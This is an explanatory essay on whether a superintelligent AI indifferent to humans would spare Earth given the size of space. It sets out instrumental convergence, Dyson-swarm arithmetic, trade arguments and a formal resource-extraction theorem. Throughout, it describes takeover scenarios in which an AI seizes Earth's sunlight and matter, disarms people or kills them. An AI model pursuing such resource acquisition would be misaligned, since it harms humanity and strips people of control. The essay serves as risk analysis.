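# Would a superintelligence spare Earth because space is so large?

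## The claim that space makes Earth negligible, and the quantities behind it

Whether a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because space is so large is part of the wider debate over whether advanced AI could end humanity. A superintelligence is an AI far better than any human, or all humanity together, at nearly every mental task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word in 2014. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, an essay that builds on his usage, lists chess, calculus, writing novels and persuading people among those tasks. Nobody has built such a system. Many researchers fear that one with the wrong goals would carry out a takeover, in which AIs seize effectively all power from humans without their agreement. People who agree about the takeover still disagree about what would happen to the planet afterwards.

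The best-known bleak answer comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a chapter for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else" (Yudkowsky 2007). The AI he describes is indifferent to human survival, and it kills people roughly as a builder kills ants when digging foundations.

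The claim about space is a direct reply to that line. Atoms are not scarce, and nearly all of them are somewhere else. Yudkowsky calls the reply common among "e/accs" (effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster) in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. The website for the book that he wrote with Nate Soares, also of MIRI, includes it in a list of familiar hopes, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Resources for Chapter 5*, in the form "It's a big universe. Why wouldn't AI just leave us alone?" Set out as an argument, it goes like this:

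1. Space holds vastly more matter and energy than Earth does.
2. A superintelligence could reach that matter and energy and use it.
3. So a superintelligence has no reason to take Earth, and will leave the planet and its people alone.

Premise 1 is plain astronomy. Premise 2 is a forecast, but hardly anyone in this debate disputes it, since an AI that could not get into space would have only Earth to use. Step 3 does not follow from these premises, because neither covers what the AI wants. The argument needs a further premise about motives, and its defenders supply different ones.

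### Three versions of the claim

In the *no-motive* version, the AI has no reason to come to Earth because it can get far more of whatever it needs elsewhere, and the little that Earth holds would make no difference to it. This version relies on the unstated premise that an agent with plenty has no use for slightly more.

In the *moving-away* version, the AI will leave for somewhere better because Earth is a cramped and inhabited place for a machine civilization. The hidden premise is that leaving means giving up Earth. That is true for a person who emigrates, but much less obvious for an AI that can copy itself and build machines in both places.

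The *small-price* version concedes that Earth would be of some use to the AI, but holds that sparing it would take so little of the AI's resources that the AI will do so anyway. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* responds in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* that almost nobody keeps a pile of forty-one stones at home, though doing so would take almost no effort. The AI would still need a reason to spare Earth, however little it gave up. Yudkowsky makes the same point by comparing the AI to a billionaire who will not hand over $77. The argument is much stronger if the AI cares about people even very slightly, but then people survive because the AI cares, and the size of space only makes sparing them a smaller sacrifice.

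Each version needs its own test, because evidence for one may not bear on the others. Proof that AIs would run better in orbit would support the moving-away version, but it wouldn't show whether they would also want the Earth. Yudkowsky complains in the MIRI essay that his opponents switch arguments halfway: when he replies that an AI would not give up sunlight for no reason, they answer that AIs will love humans as parents do. But the post he was answering assumed that nobody could make an AI care about people, and it relied only on the size of the Solar System. A fair test of that form of the claim should therefore assume an AI that is indifferent to people.

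### Why most goals make resources useful

The case against the claim starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that some things help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro put this idea forward, followed by Bostrom. An AI that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to make paperclips have unrelated final goals, but both do better with more energy, material and computers. So someone who knows nothing about an AI's goals could still guess that it will want resources.

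The guess is most likely to be right for a maximizer, an agent that always prefers the option with more of what it values, however small the gain. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the standard formal model, the expected utility maximizer: the agent assigns a number to every possible outcome and follows the plan with the highest average, weighting each outcome's number by its probability. Such agents can come into conflict even if their goals aren't opposed. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if either project could fail for lack of energy, the two people would compete for it.

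A small piece of mathematics sits underneath this. Write Π₁ for the set of plans open to an AI that leaves Earth alone, and Π₂ for the set open to an AI that may also use Earth. Every plan in Π₁ is in Π₂ as well, since an AI that may use Earth can still decline to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the general result, where V is the expected value of a plan by the AI's own lights and "sup" is the best value that the plans in a set can reach or approach:

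sup V over Π₂ ≥ sup V over Π₁

Extra options cannot make the best attainable result worse, provided that the old options remain available and are no harder to use. But they may not improve it either, and the whole dispute is about whether adding Earth would. According to the paper, a resource may be irrelevant to a goal, take too much effort to obtain, or bring risks. In any of those cases, the AI gains nothing from having Earth as an option.

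In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. In his view, the leading arguments do not establish the third and strongest claim. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. This is a serious objection to the wider case for AI risk, but it gives less support to the claim about space. Thorstad would not rob the bank because he cares about something besides money, whereas an indifferent AI has no such care for people.

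Tarsney takes a middle position. He imagines drawing an agent's goals at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and asks which options most of those goals would recommend. He finds that power is useful in that sense, but often nobody can rank the agent's options by power without already knowing its goals, so the result is of little use for prediction. It is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, such as a superintelligence that could take over the Solar System.

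Not every agent is a maximizer. A satisficer stops once an outcome is good enough, and one that needed only a few gigawatts of solar power would fit the no-motive version of the claim. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky gives two reasons not to count on getting a satisficer. Building a maximizer to do the work is itself a "good enough" plan, so nothing in a satisficer's goals stops it from building one. He also expects that if training leaves an AI with a hundred jumbled wants, at least one will have no limit, so that a little more energy always satisfies it a little more. Neither reason is a proof, because the first shows only that a satisficer might build a maximizer, when it might as easily do something harmless, and the second is a guess about what training produces. Even a satisficer that never built a maximizer might not spare Earth, because "good enough" does not specify where it gets its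 supplies. One that wanted a millionth of the Sun's output would leave nearly all of it alone and could still use up Earth if it started here.

### How small Earth is

Sunlight spreads out evenly in all directions. By the time it has travelled the distance d from the Sun to Earth, it covers a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth, with radius r, blocks a disc of that light with an area of πr². Dividing the disc by the sphere cancels the π and gives Earth's share of sunlight:

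πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²

Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun about 150 billion metres, so the share is (6.4 million / 300 billion)², or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is 4.5 parts in ten billion, or one part in 2.2 billion. (The *negligible expense* page of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has the "one part in 2.2 billion" right, but the percentage printed beside it is a hundred times too large. The correct figure is 0.000000045 percent.)

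Multiplying the share by the Sun's total output converts it to watts. The International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015) gives the reference value astronomers use for that output. Clouds, ice and other bright surfaces reflect about 29 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and the planet absorbs the other 71 percent, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Earth’s Energy Budget*. For comparison, the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average of about 19 trillion watts. The masses below follow from *Astrodynamic Parameters*, a table from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

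| Quantity | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 1 |
| Sunlight Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output |
| Sunlight Earth absorbs | about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output |
| Present human energy use | 1.9 × 10¹³ W | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output |
| Earth's mass | 6.0 × 10²⁴ kg | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ of the Solar System; 0.22% (1 part in 447) of the planets alone |

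The last row matters because Earth's share of the Solar System's matter is far larger than its share of the Sun's light. Almost all of that matter is in the Sun, where it is hard to get at, and most of the rest is in Jupiter and Saturn, which are mainly hydrogen and helium. Earth has about half the mass of the four rocky planets. So an AI that wanted rock and metal in bulk would not find Earth negligible, though it might well prefer smaller bodies with weaker gravity.

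To use more than a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, an AI would need something like a Dyson swarm, a vast number of orbiting collectors that together catch much or all of a star's light. The physicist Freeman Dyson described the idea in 1960. Nobody has come close to building one, but the orbits look workable in theory. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) finds that, within certain limits, either a few gigantic reflecting discs or many small ones can circle a star stably without active control, although collisions remain a hazard.

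Earth's share of the available energy becomes much smaller when we count sources beyond the Sun. The reachable universe is the set of galaxies that a civilization could still get to. Because the expansion of space is speeding up, light that leaves today will never reach galaxies beyond a boundary that cosmologists call the event horizon. Most of the galaxies in very deep telescope images have already crossed it, as the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) puts the horizon 16.5 billion light years away, with about 20 billion galaxies inside it that together emit about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts of starlight. The sunlight that reaches Earth is about four parts in 10³⁰ of that. These limits depend on the standard model of cosmology, and Ord warns that they would change if the expansion did not keep accelerating.

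He also calculates how much is lost by waiting. The reachable universe loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year, a tiny fraction that still amounts to roughly three galaxies.

### Share and marginal value

Every figure in the table is a share or can become one, and the claim about space draws its force from how small the shares are. An agent deciding whether to take something has a different sum to do. It needs the *marginal value*: what the thing would add to everything the agent already has, less the cost of taking it. If V(R) is the value an AI can get from resources R, e is what Earth would add, and c is the cost of taking it (counted in the same units as V), then the AI gains by taking Earth when

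V(R + e) − V(R) > c

The share, e/(R + e), does not appear in that line. A mining company likewise decides whether to open another mine by whether the new one will pay for itself, even if it already owns a thousand. Whether the size of R matters depends on the shape of V. If an AI wants as much computation as possible and values each unit equally, V(R + e) − V(R) is the same whether R is one asteroid or a billion galaxies, so the size of space has no bearing on its decision. If each doubling of resources is instead worth the same as the last, V is the logarithm of R. For an AI that already has the whole Sun, Earth's sunlight then adds about e/R, or 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, while a doubling adds about 0.7. A maximizer would still take Earth for that tiny gain if it lost even less by doing so. The gain is exactly zero only for a satisficer that has already reached its target.

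Nate Soares makes the same point about living matter in *But why would the AI kill us?* He argues that an indifferent AI would consider whether the biosphere holds more energy than it takes to extract, and that comparing it with the Sun is irrelevant because the AI can harvest both. He recalls, but warns that he has not rechecked, that burning the living things on a square metre of ground yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same patch. If that is right for the planet as a whole, all life on Earth holds about ten days of Earth's sunlight, which the Sun gives off in less than a thousandth of a second. That is a tiny share of the Sun's output, but it is still worth collecting if the AI gains more energy than it uses, especially early on, before it has anything else to burn.

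The cost c supports the claim, and it includes the machines' time as well as fuel. Machines stripping the Earth can't strip an asteroid at the same time, so if the asteroid gives a better return, the AI should start there. This is a reason to delay taking Earth, but it would be a reason never to take it only if machines stayed scarce permanently. An AI that can build more machines doesn't have that shortage.

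The best support for the argument that an AI would give up little by sparing Earth comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. In a comment replying to Soares, he wrote that the extra resources an AI could get by killing humanity are between a billionth and a trillionth of its total. He did not conclude that the AI would spare anyone, but argued that with so little at stake, even a very faint preference about humans, for or against, would outweigh those resources.

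## A Dyson swarm that could leave Earth its sunlight

Christiano's point depends on the AI having some preference about humans, however faint. Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* considers an AI that has none. In the essay, a superintelligence encloses the Sun in a Dyson swarm, and people ask it to leave a gap so that Earth keeps getting daylight and not just the infrared glow from the backs of the collectors. The AI would give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sunlight it could collect. The same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who had about $170 billion at the time, is $77. Yudkowsky writes that Arnault would refuse if asked for that $77.

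The $77 is a minimum, because it counts only the light that lands on Earth and treats the Sun as a point. The Sun is more than a hundred times as wide as Earth. For the whole Sun to be visible from Earth through a swarm at Mercury's distance, the gap would need a radius of about 430,000 kilometres, which would let through roughly fourteen millionths of the Sun's output. On Arnault's scale that is $2.3 million. Extra collectors farther out could catch the light that missed Earth and bring the loss down towards $77.

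Collectors near the Sun orbit faster than Earth does, so they would keep crossing the line between Earth and the Sun, and the AI would have to turn each one edge-on as it passed. It would also have to keep the swarm's infrared radiation from overheating Earth. All this is probably easy for a builder of Dyson swarms, but an AI pursuing only its own project would not do it by accident, so it would have to choose to spare Earth.

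### A small price is not a motive

Written out in full, the inference runs as follows:

1. The AI encloses the Sun because a little more energy always lets it get a little more of what it wants.
2. Leaving a gap for Earth costs it a little energy.
3. Nothing that it wants depends on whether Earth has daylight.
4. So the swarm without the gap is slightly better by the AI's lights, and the AI builds that one.

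Step 1 rules out an AI that would be satisfied with a few gigawatts and stop there. If that step holds, the AI has the same reason to build the last patch of the swarm as it had to build the rest.

A little notation shows where the size of the Solar System comes in. Let p be the cost of the gap as a fraction of the AI's income, and let w be the largest fraction it would give up to keep Earth lit. The AI leaves the gap only if

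w > p

An indifferent AI has w = 0, so the condition fails for any positive p. Giving the AI more stars makes p smaller but never zero. The AI's total energy matters only when w is above zero. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its energy for Earth would leave the gap if it had the Sun's whole output, but not if it had only a tenth of it, because the gap would then take 4.5 billionths of its energy.

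Yudkowsky also argues that if somebody did manage to build an AI that wanted people to live, it would not need a large Solar System to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that strikes Earth. His figure leaves out industry and the crops that turn sunlight into food, so it is much too low for a civilization. Humanity's entire present energy supply is about 24 times as much, but that is still only a hundredth of one percent of Earth's sunlight.

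### Objections to the billionaire

Arnault does give money away, as readers soon pointed out when *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* was posted on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. One reader offered a better explanation for his refusal. Giving $77 to everybody on Earth would take over $600 billion, more than three times Arnault's fortune, while the AI has only one Earth to spare. This reader thought Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction, which is closer to what people would be asking of the AI. Another reader compared humanity to the founder of a tiny firm that Arnault has seized and made enormously profitable. The founder wants to keep drawing the $77 a year that the firm used to earn, a much more sympathetic request than a stranger's.

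Yudkowsky replies that his critics read the analogy too broadly. He means that a powerful agent will not give up even a small part of its wealth for a goal in which it has no interest, not that Arnault has never done any good. Random generosity would not help either, because if Arnault spent $77 on one thing after another, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and far more than 2.2 billion things cost $77.

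A critic can answer that humans are not a random item on that list, since they built the AI. One commenter on LessWrong replied to this with a speech by an imaginary "GPT-100", which counts humans as only one of its many predecessors. If it gives humans an Earth, it says, the GPT-99s will want one too, and then the GPT-98s. It adds that humans did not set Africa aside for the other apes. Somebody replied that people do keep national parks, and that Earth's share of the planets' mass may be no larger than the parks' share of the land. (Earth's share is 0.22 percent.) The response to this was that parks mostly occupy land with little economic value.

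People keep the parks because they like wilderness, or value it for its own sake, and can afford to. A species that got nothing from wilderness would not keep them, however wealthy it was. Similarly, the fact that humans created the AI could matter a great deal to an AI that cares about where it came from, but it would give an indifferent one no reason to spare Earth.

The charity objection is right that Arnault is a poor model of an indifferent agent, because he has ordinary human sympathies. Anyone who expects AIs to acquire such sympathies can reasonably take his donations as an encouraging sign. But the argument doesn't depend on him, since the condition w > p fails when w = 0, whether or not billionaires give to charity.

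The critics have a stronger case when they question how much the essay proves. Its title is about superintelligences in general, and one reader suggested putting "unaligned" in front. Yudkowsky shows that the size of space will not save people from an AI that doesn't care about them and always has a use for more energy. He does not show that a superintelligence would have no wish to spare Earth. He believes this, but says it is "a different and longer argument", which depends on how training shapes what an AI wants.

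### Buying the sunlight

If the AI will not give the sunlight away, perhaps people could trade for it. Yudkowsky compares this to getting $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo cookie. Even if eating the cookie were worth more than $77 to Arnault, he would pay that much only if he couldn't get one for less elsewhere.

People who expect the deal to work usually rely on comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in the early nineteenth century. This principle shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

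| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| For 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
| For 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at making both hot dogs and buns. But in the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could bake 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could bake only 1.5. Trading at any exchange rate between those two figures leaves both better off. In Yudkowsky's version, the rate is two buns per hot dog. Freedonia bakes 60 buns and makes 15 hot dogs, which takes 16 + 9 = 25 hours, then swaps 30 of the buns for 15 hot dogs. Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours and bakes no buns. Both end up with 30 of each, and the trade saves Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five.

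Several commentators draw hope from this. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* uses the example of a radiologist. An hour of computing used on one patient's complicated history could have gone into thousands of routine scans, so it makes sense to leave the complicated cases to the human, even if the machine could handle them. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues a similar conclusion in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In the discussion there, defenders of this view mention that top chess players still have jobs even though cheap programs beat every human.

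But Ricardo's principle does not guarantee anybody a living. If the Sylvanians became a thousand times slower at both jobs, the ratio of 1.5 buns per hot dog would not change, so the same swap would still help both countries and save Sylvania a tenth of its labour. Yet 30 hot dogs in buns would take the Sylvanians 45,000 hours, or more than five years of one person working day and night, so they would starve despite the gains from trade. A commenter on Tabarrok's post wrote, "Comparative advantage alone doesn't mean you get to eat". Econlib also accepts that the principle does not determine how the two sides divide the gains.

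Horses are the usual example. They presumably still had a comparative advantage at something after the car arrived, but their numbers collapsed because the work they could still do was often worth less than their hay. Charles Dillon notes in *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* that people now keep far fewer horses, largely for entertainment. He knows of no economic law that guarantees enough jobs for everybody who wants one, or that those jobs will pay above any particular level.

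In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) thinks that people will do better alongside AIs than horses did alongside engines, because people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs and can specialize in the work AIs leave to them. He doesn't claim that high wages are certain. His forecast is reasonable for AIs that are expensive to run and have gaps in their abilities. It is much less well supported for a superintelligence that is better than people at nearly everything and can copy itself cheaply. Chess players still earn a living although computers beat them, but only because people enjoy watching people play, and a superintelligence would have to share that taste for the example to apply.

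### Trading with people or taking what they have

Besides the problem of low wages, the hot dog example leaves out the possibility that Freedonia could take over Sylvania's kitchens. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* makes this omission easy to see with an example measured in energy. A person needs 10,000 joules to make a hamburger and the same to make a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

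The AI gains 10 joules from this trade, but if it took the 10,000 joules that the person spent on the video, it could make 500 videos. This is Yudkowsky's point when he says that Ricardo's principle does not imply that Earth can produce more with $77 of sunlight than a superintelligence can. He makes the same point about the European conquest of the Americas, where trade with Native Americans was profitable but their labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than their land.

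In terms of the earlier condition for taking Earth, the profit from trading with people is one more thing that the AI would lose. Call that profit T. The AI then gains by taking Earth when

V(R + e) − V(R) > c + T

If T is 10 joules for every 10,000 that people use, the result depends almost entirely on c, the cost of taking. The LessWrong user Sherrinford reaches the same conclusion in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, arguing that Ricardo's principle predicts mutual benefit only under certain conditions and that nobody has to trade with people whose resources they can simply take.

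The most developed case for trade is therefore about what an AI would lose by attacking humans. A commenter in the thread under *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues that even a much stronger power usually loses more by war than by compromise. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, which has no army, but it doesn't because even the small losses from an invasion would exceed the gains. An AI that turned on humans would have to overcome their resistance and break the laws that other agents live by, and it would gain a reputation for violence among other AIs. In return it would get atoms that it could easily find elsewhere. The size of space does help this argument a little, because Earth's atoms are less valuable when substitutes are plentiful.

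The comparison with Costa Rica works better for human bodies than for sunlight. Humanity uses about as much energy in a year as sunlight delivers to Earth in an hour. If the AI used that much energy to fight a war for the sunlight, it could recover it in about an hour, and the sunlight would keep coming for billions of years. The AI also wouldn't need to fight a war on Earth, because its collectors orbit close to the Sun and it could darken the planet by leaving them where they are. The remaining possible deterrent is the harm that other AIs could do to it.

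The commenter expects many AIs, most of them well short of superintelligence because smarter models cost more to run. These AIs would live under a legal system descended from ours and enforce it on one another. Someone replied that in such a world AIs would end up producing everything while humans lived off investments or taxes, and that the AIs would only have to agree among themselves to stop paying. The commenter answered that agreement may be harder than it sounds, because there is no obvious line between humans who produce nothing and AIs who produce everything. The commenter added that an AI that helps expropriate one group sets a precedent that others could later use against it.

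Both are guessing about a society that nobody has seen. The legal argument describes an arrangement that could protect people for a long time if several powerful AIs exist and none can overrule the rest. The argument is much weaker after a takeover by one AI, or by a group that has already settled its differences. Even where it succeeds, people keep their sunlight because other agents have an interest in enforcing property rights, and that interest doesn't depend on the size of the solar system.

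Animals with unequal power can still benefit each other. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* describes gelada monkeys that let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young. The most likely explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away, while the monkeys' presence helps the wolves catch rodents, which are easier food than a baby gelada. People and bees also benefit from each other, though the gap in power is much larger. These partnerships last because each side offers something the other can't easily replace. But Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people haven't replaced cows because nobody can yet rearrange a cow's atoms into something more useful. He expects an AI to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into better trading partners.

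### The answer in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in a chapter on what an AI would want in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they reject a list of reasons people give for expecting to survive. Huntington (2026), a physician who reviewed the book for *Family Medicine*, quotes the list from page 84: humans will not be good trading partners, the AI will not need them, they will not make good pets, and it will not leave them alone. The book's companion page, *Its Favorite Things*, bases these conclusions mainly on the claims that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a small amount.

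*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence would not leave Earth alone, just as it would not leave a gap in its Dyson swarm for Earth's sunlight, because it would gain more by using the resources itself. In *Book Review*, a long summary of the book, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, says of leaving Earth alone that "the AI can do better by not doing so". He agrees with most of the book but would put "probably" before "dies" in its title.

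He lists two further reasons that have little to do with how small a share of the available resources Earth represents. One is that people could cause trouble by firing nuclear weapons or building a second superintelligence to compete with the first. This could move even an AI with no use for Earth's matter or sunlight, so it counts against the version of the claim about space that says an AI would have no motive to harm Earth. It is also a weaker reason for extinction than it seems, because an AI in control of the Solar System could take away people's weapons and computers and leave them alive. Soares answers that taking people apart is probably easier than guarding against whatever they build next. The other reason is that an AI can generate less energy on Earth if it has to keep the planet cool enough for people.

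In the book's fictional scenario, as The Spectator retells it, an AI called Sable covers so much ground and sky with solar cells that crops fail. Its fusion generators copy themselves every hour until the oceans boil, and it goes into space only after that. The story illustrates how the authors see the choice between Earth and the stars, but it proves nothing. Sable takes Earth first because it starts there, and it loses nothing in space by doing so.

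AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) recounts a real precedent: most people wish orangutans well, but people clear their forests anyway because they want the land. This example is in one way harsher than Arnault's $77, because humans do care a little about orangutans and still destroy their habitat. It is also less decisive, since orangutans are not extinct, partly because some people care enough to pay for reserves.

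Critics of the book mostly attack its premise about what AIs will want. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no testable theory for their central claim that AIs trained by anything like present methods will have preferences very different from ours, and that they rely on an analogy with evolution instead of evidence. If the critics are right and training on human writing leaves an AI with some real concern for people, w is no longer zero, and how little the AI would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight begins to count in humanity's favour. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that slight concern would be enough. They argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI with a faint wish to preserve people would probably want to alter them first.

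## An agent that takes resources from a region it does not value

The reasoning about the swarm should hold for any resource in a place that an AI does not care about. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns this reasoning into a mathematical model and proves a theorem. The paper responds in part to the physicist Frank Tipler, who thought powerful AIs would leave people in peace because the universe has plenty for everyone.

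### The model and the theorem

The model divides the universe into regions, each in some state at every step. The agent chooses an action for each region and divides a pool of resources among the regions. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent allocates to it. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Resources can include energy, matter and technology, such as the spacecraft an agent needs to act in distant regions.

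The agent's utility, the number it tries to make as large as possible, has one term for each region:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the state in which region i ends up. The agent knows all the rules and follows a plan with the highest total. The theorem uses four definitions:

- The agent is *indifferent* to region i if Uᵢ is the same whatever state the region is in.
- A *null action* produces no new resources.
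- A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that produces some new resources and never returns less than the agent put in.
- A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a plan for the other regions if it needs only resources that the other plan leaves idle.

Solar panels are the paper's example of a cheap lunch, because they return the energy used to make them. The formal definition is stricter. It does not let the agent reduce its resources even for one step, so panels that took a year to return that energy would not qualify. An agent that cares only about the final total would build them anyway, so the theorem leaves out some cases in which the agent would take resources.

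Now let u be the best total the agent can reach in the other regions without any resources from region i. Suppose that some plan b for those regions does better:

U(b) > u

Suppose also that a cheap lunch in region i is compatible with b and supplies the extra resources b needs. If the agent is indifferent to region i, then all its optimal strategies include a non-null action there, meaning that it always takes something from the region.

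Any plan that takes nothing from region i can score at most u elsewhere, which is less than b scores there. The two plans score the same inside region i because the agent is indifferent to what happens there. So the plan that takes nothing has a lower total and cannot be optimal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that this will look trivial to anyone who already found the idea obvious.

The theorem guarantees only that the agent takes a non-null action, which is a single act of extraction, and one mine in an empty desert would be enough. The paper needs an example to show an agent stripping a whole region.

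### Ten bits at home and a million in space

In the paper's "Bit Universe", each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which ruins that bit permanently and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

A simple example has two regions, home and space. Home has ten bits, in whatever pattern its inhabitants like, and the AI is indifferent to them. Space has 1,000 bits, all 0, which the AI wants to turn into 1s. (The paper makes all regions the same size, but the argument doesn't depend on that.) If the AI leaves home alone, it has to burn half of space to get the energy to flip the other half, and ends up with 500 ones. If it also burns the ten bits at home, it needs to burn only 495 in space and can flip the other 505.

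| Bits in space | Ones if the AI spares home | Ones if it burns home | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 505 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500,005 | 5 |

Space is 50,000 times larger in the last row than in the first, but the gain from burning home is the same. The energy needed to extract the home bits does change the decision. If extraction took 8 units of energy, the AI would still burn all ten bits and finish with 501 ones instead of 500. If it took 12, the AI would leave them alone, even in the universe with only 20 bits of space.

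Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer Tipler with the biosphere argument that Soares later repeated, and they give the figures behind its tenfold ratio. A square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living things on it hold about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. They find it implausible that collecting this energy would take more than it yields, since humans already live on a surplus from the same biosphere with much cruder tools than a superintelligence would have.

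Tarsney objects that results like this one depend on particular rules about regions and resources, so they give only limited support to a general claim about power-seeking. That matters less here, because the claim about space also involves one AI that can move resources between several places. The model's other simplifications are more troubling. Its agent makes no mistakes, and regions affect one another only through the resources the agent moves, so smoke or heat can't drift from one region to the next. Thorstad's doubt that agents will seek power catastrophically just because power is useful also applies, because the theorem assumes an agent with no scruples to weigh against the gain.

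### What would keep the agent out

The AI has a reason not to extract resources from a region if doing so would use more than it yields. That reason has nothing to do with the inhabitants, and it disappears once better machines make extraction worthwhile. It also applies only to extraction. In the model, paving over a region to no purpose is a null action, and an indifferent AI would have no objection to it.

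Goals that the AI can fully satisfy have a weaker effect. If every bit in space is already a 1, burning home neither helps nor hinders the AI's goal. Burning home and sparing it are then both optimal, and the model doesn't determine which the AI will do, so a very small consideration could decide it. This is the one case in which the abundance of space helps, since a large enough supply elsewhere may satisfy the AI before it needs anything from home.

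However, an AI whose goal has an upper limit may still keep taking resources. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to have one particular car painted red. It could keep using energy to become more certain that the car is red and to build defences so that nobody can ever paint it blue. Suppose it is 99.9 percent sure of success, and Earth's resources would raise that to 99.91 percent. A maximizer takes them if doing so would reduce its chance of success by less than they would add. A satisficer with a threshold of 99 percent has already stopped, so whether an AI stops depends more on its threshold than on how modest its goal is.

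An AI that strongly discounts later gains has a reason to turn down slow projects. The 2016 agent counts only the final state, so it will wait any length of time for a net gain. Suppose instead that an AI values a gain 10 percent less for each year it has to wait. If a machine uses one unit of energy now and returns two in ten years, that return is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.7 units, so the AI doesn't build it. At 1 percent a year, the return is worth about 1.8 units and the AI builds the machine. But the slowest projects are mostly the distant ones. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, while an AI that starts on Earth can use the planet's resources right away, so discounting would protect other stars much better than it protects us.

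A deadline works in a similar way. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible by Friday doesn't care what happens to anything after that. It has no use for a mine that opens on Saturday, but it has a strong reason to use whatever it can reach by Thursday.

Limiting an AI's goal to one region of space does not by itself confine the AI to that region. The theorem already assumes such a goal. The AI in the Bit Universe cares only about space, and it burns the home bits to get what it wants there. Limiting the AI's actions would help. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of a chess program that considers only legal moves. It plays far better than any human and never tries to hack its opponent. The post also describes a trading AI that makes the trade a pure profit-seeker would make if that trade is legal, and otherwise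 makes none.

An AI like this could choose to spare Earth, because it would count the act of taking the planet against its plan. The 2016 theorem does not apply to it, since the agent in the theorem judges only how the regions end up. The post's author thinks companies will often want such AIs because they are easier to trust with money and machinery, but concedes that this preference will weaken as AIs approach superintelligence and people give them broader authority.

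### Whether an easygoing AI would last

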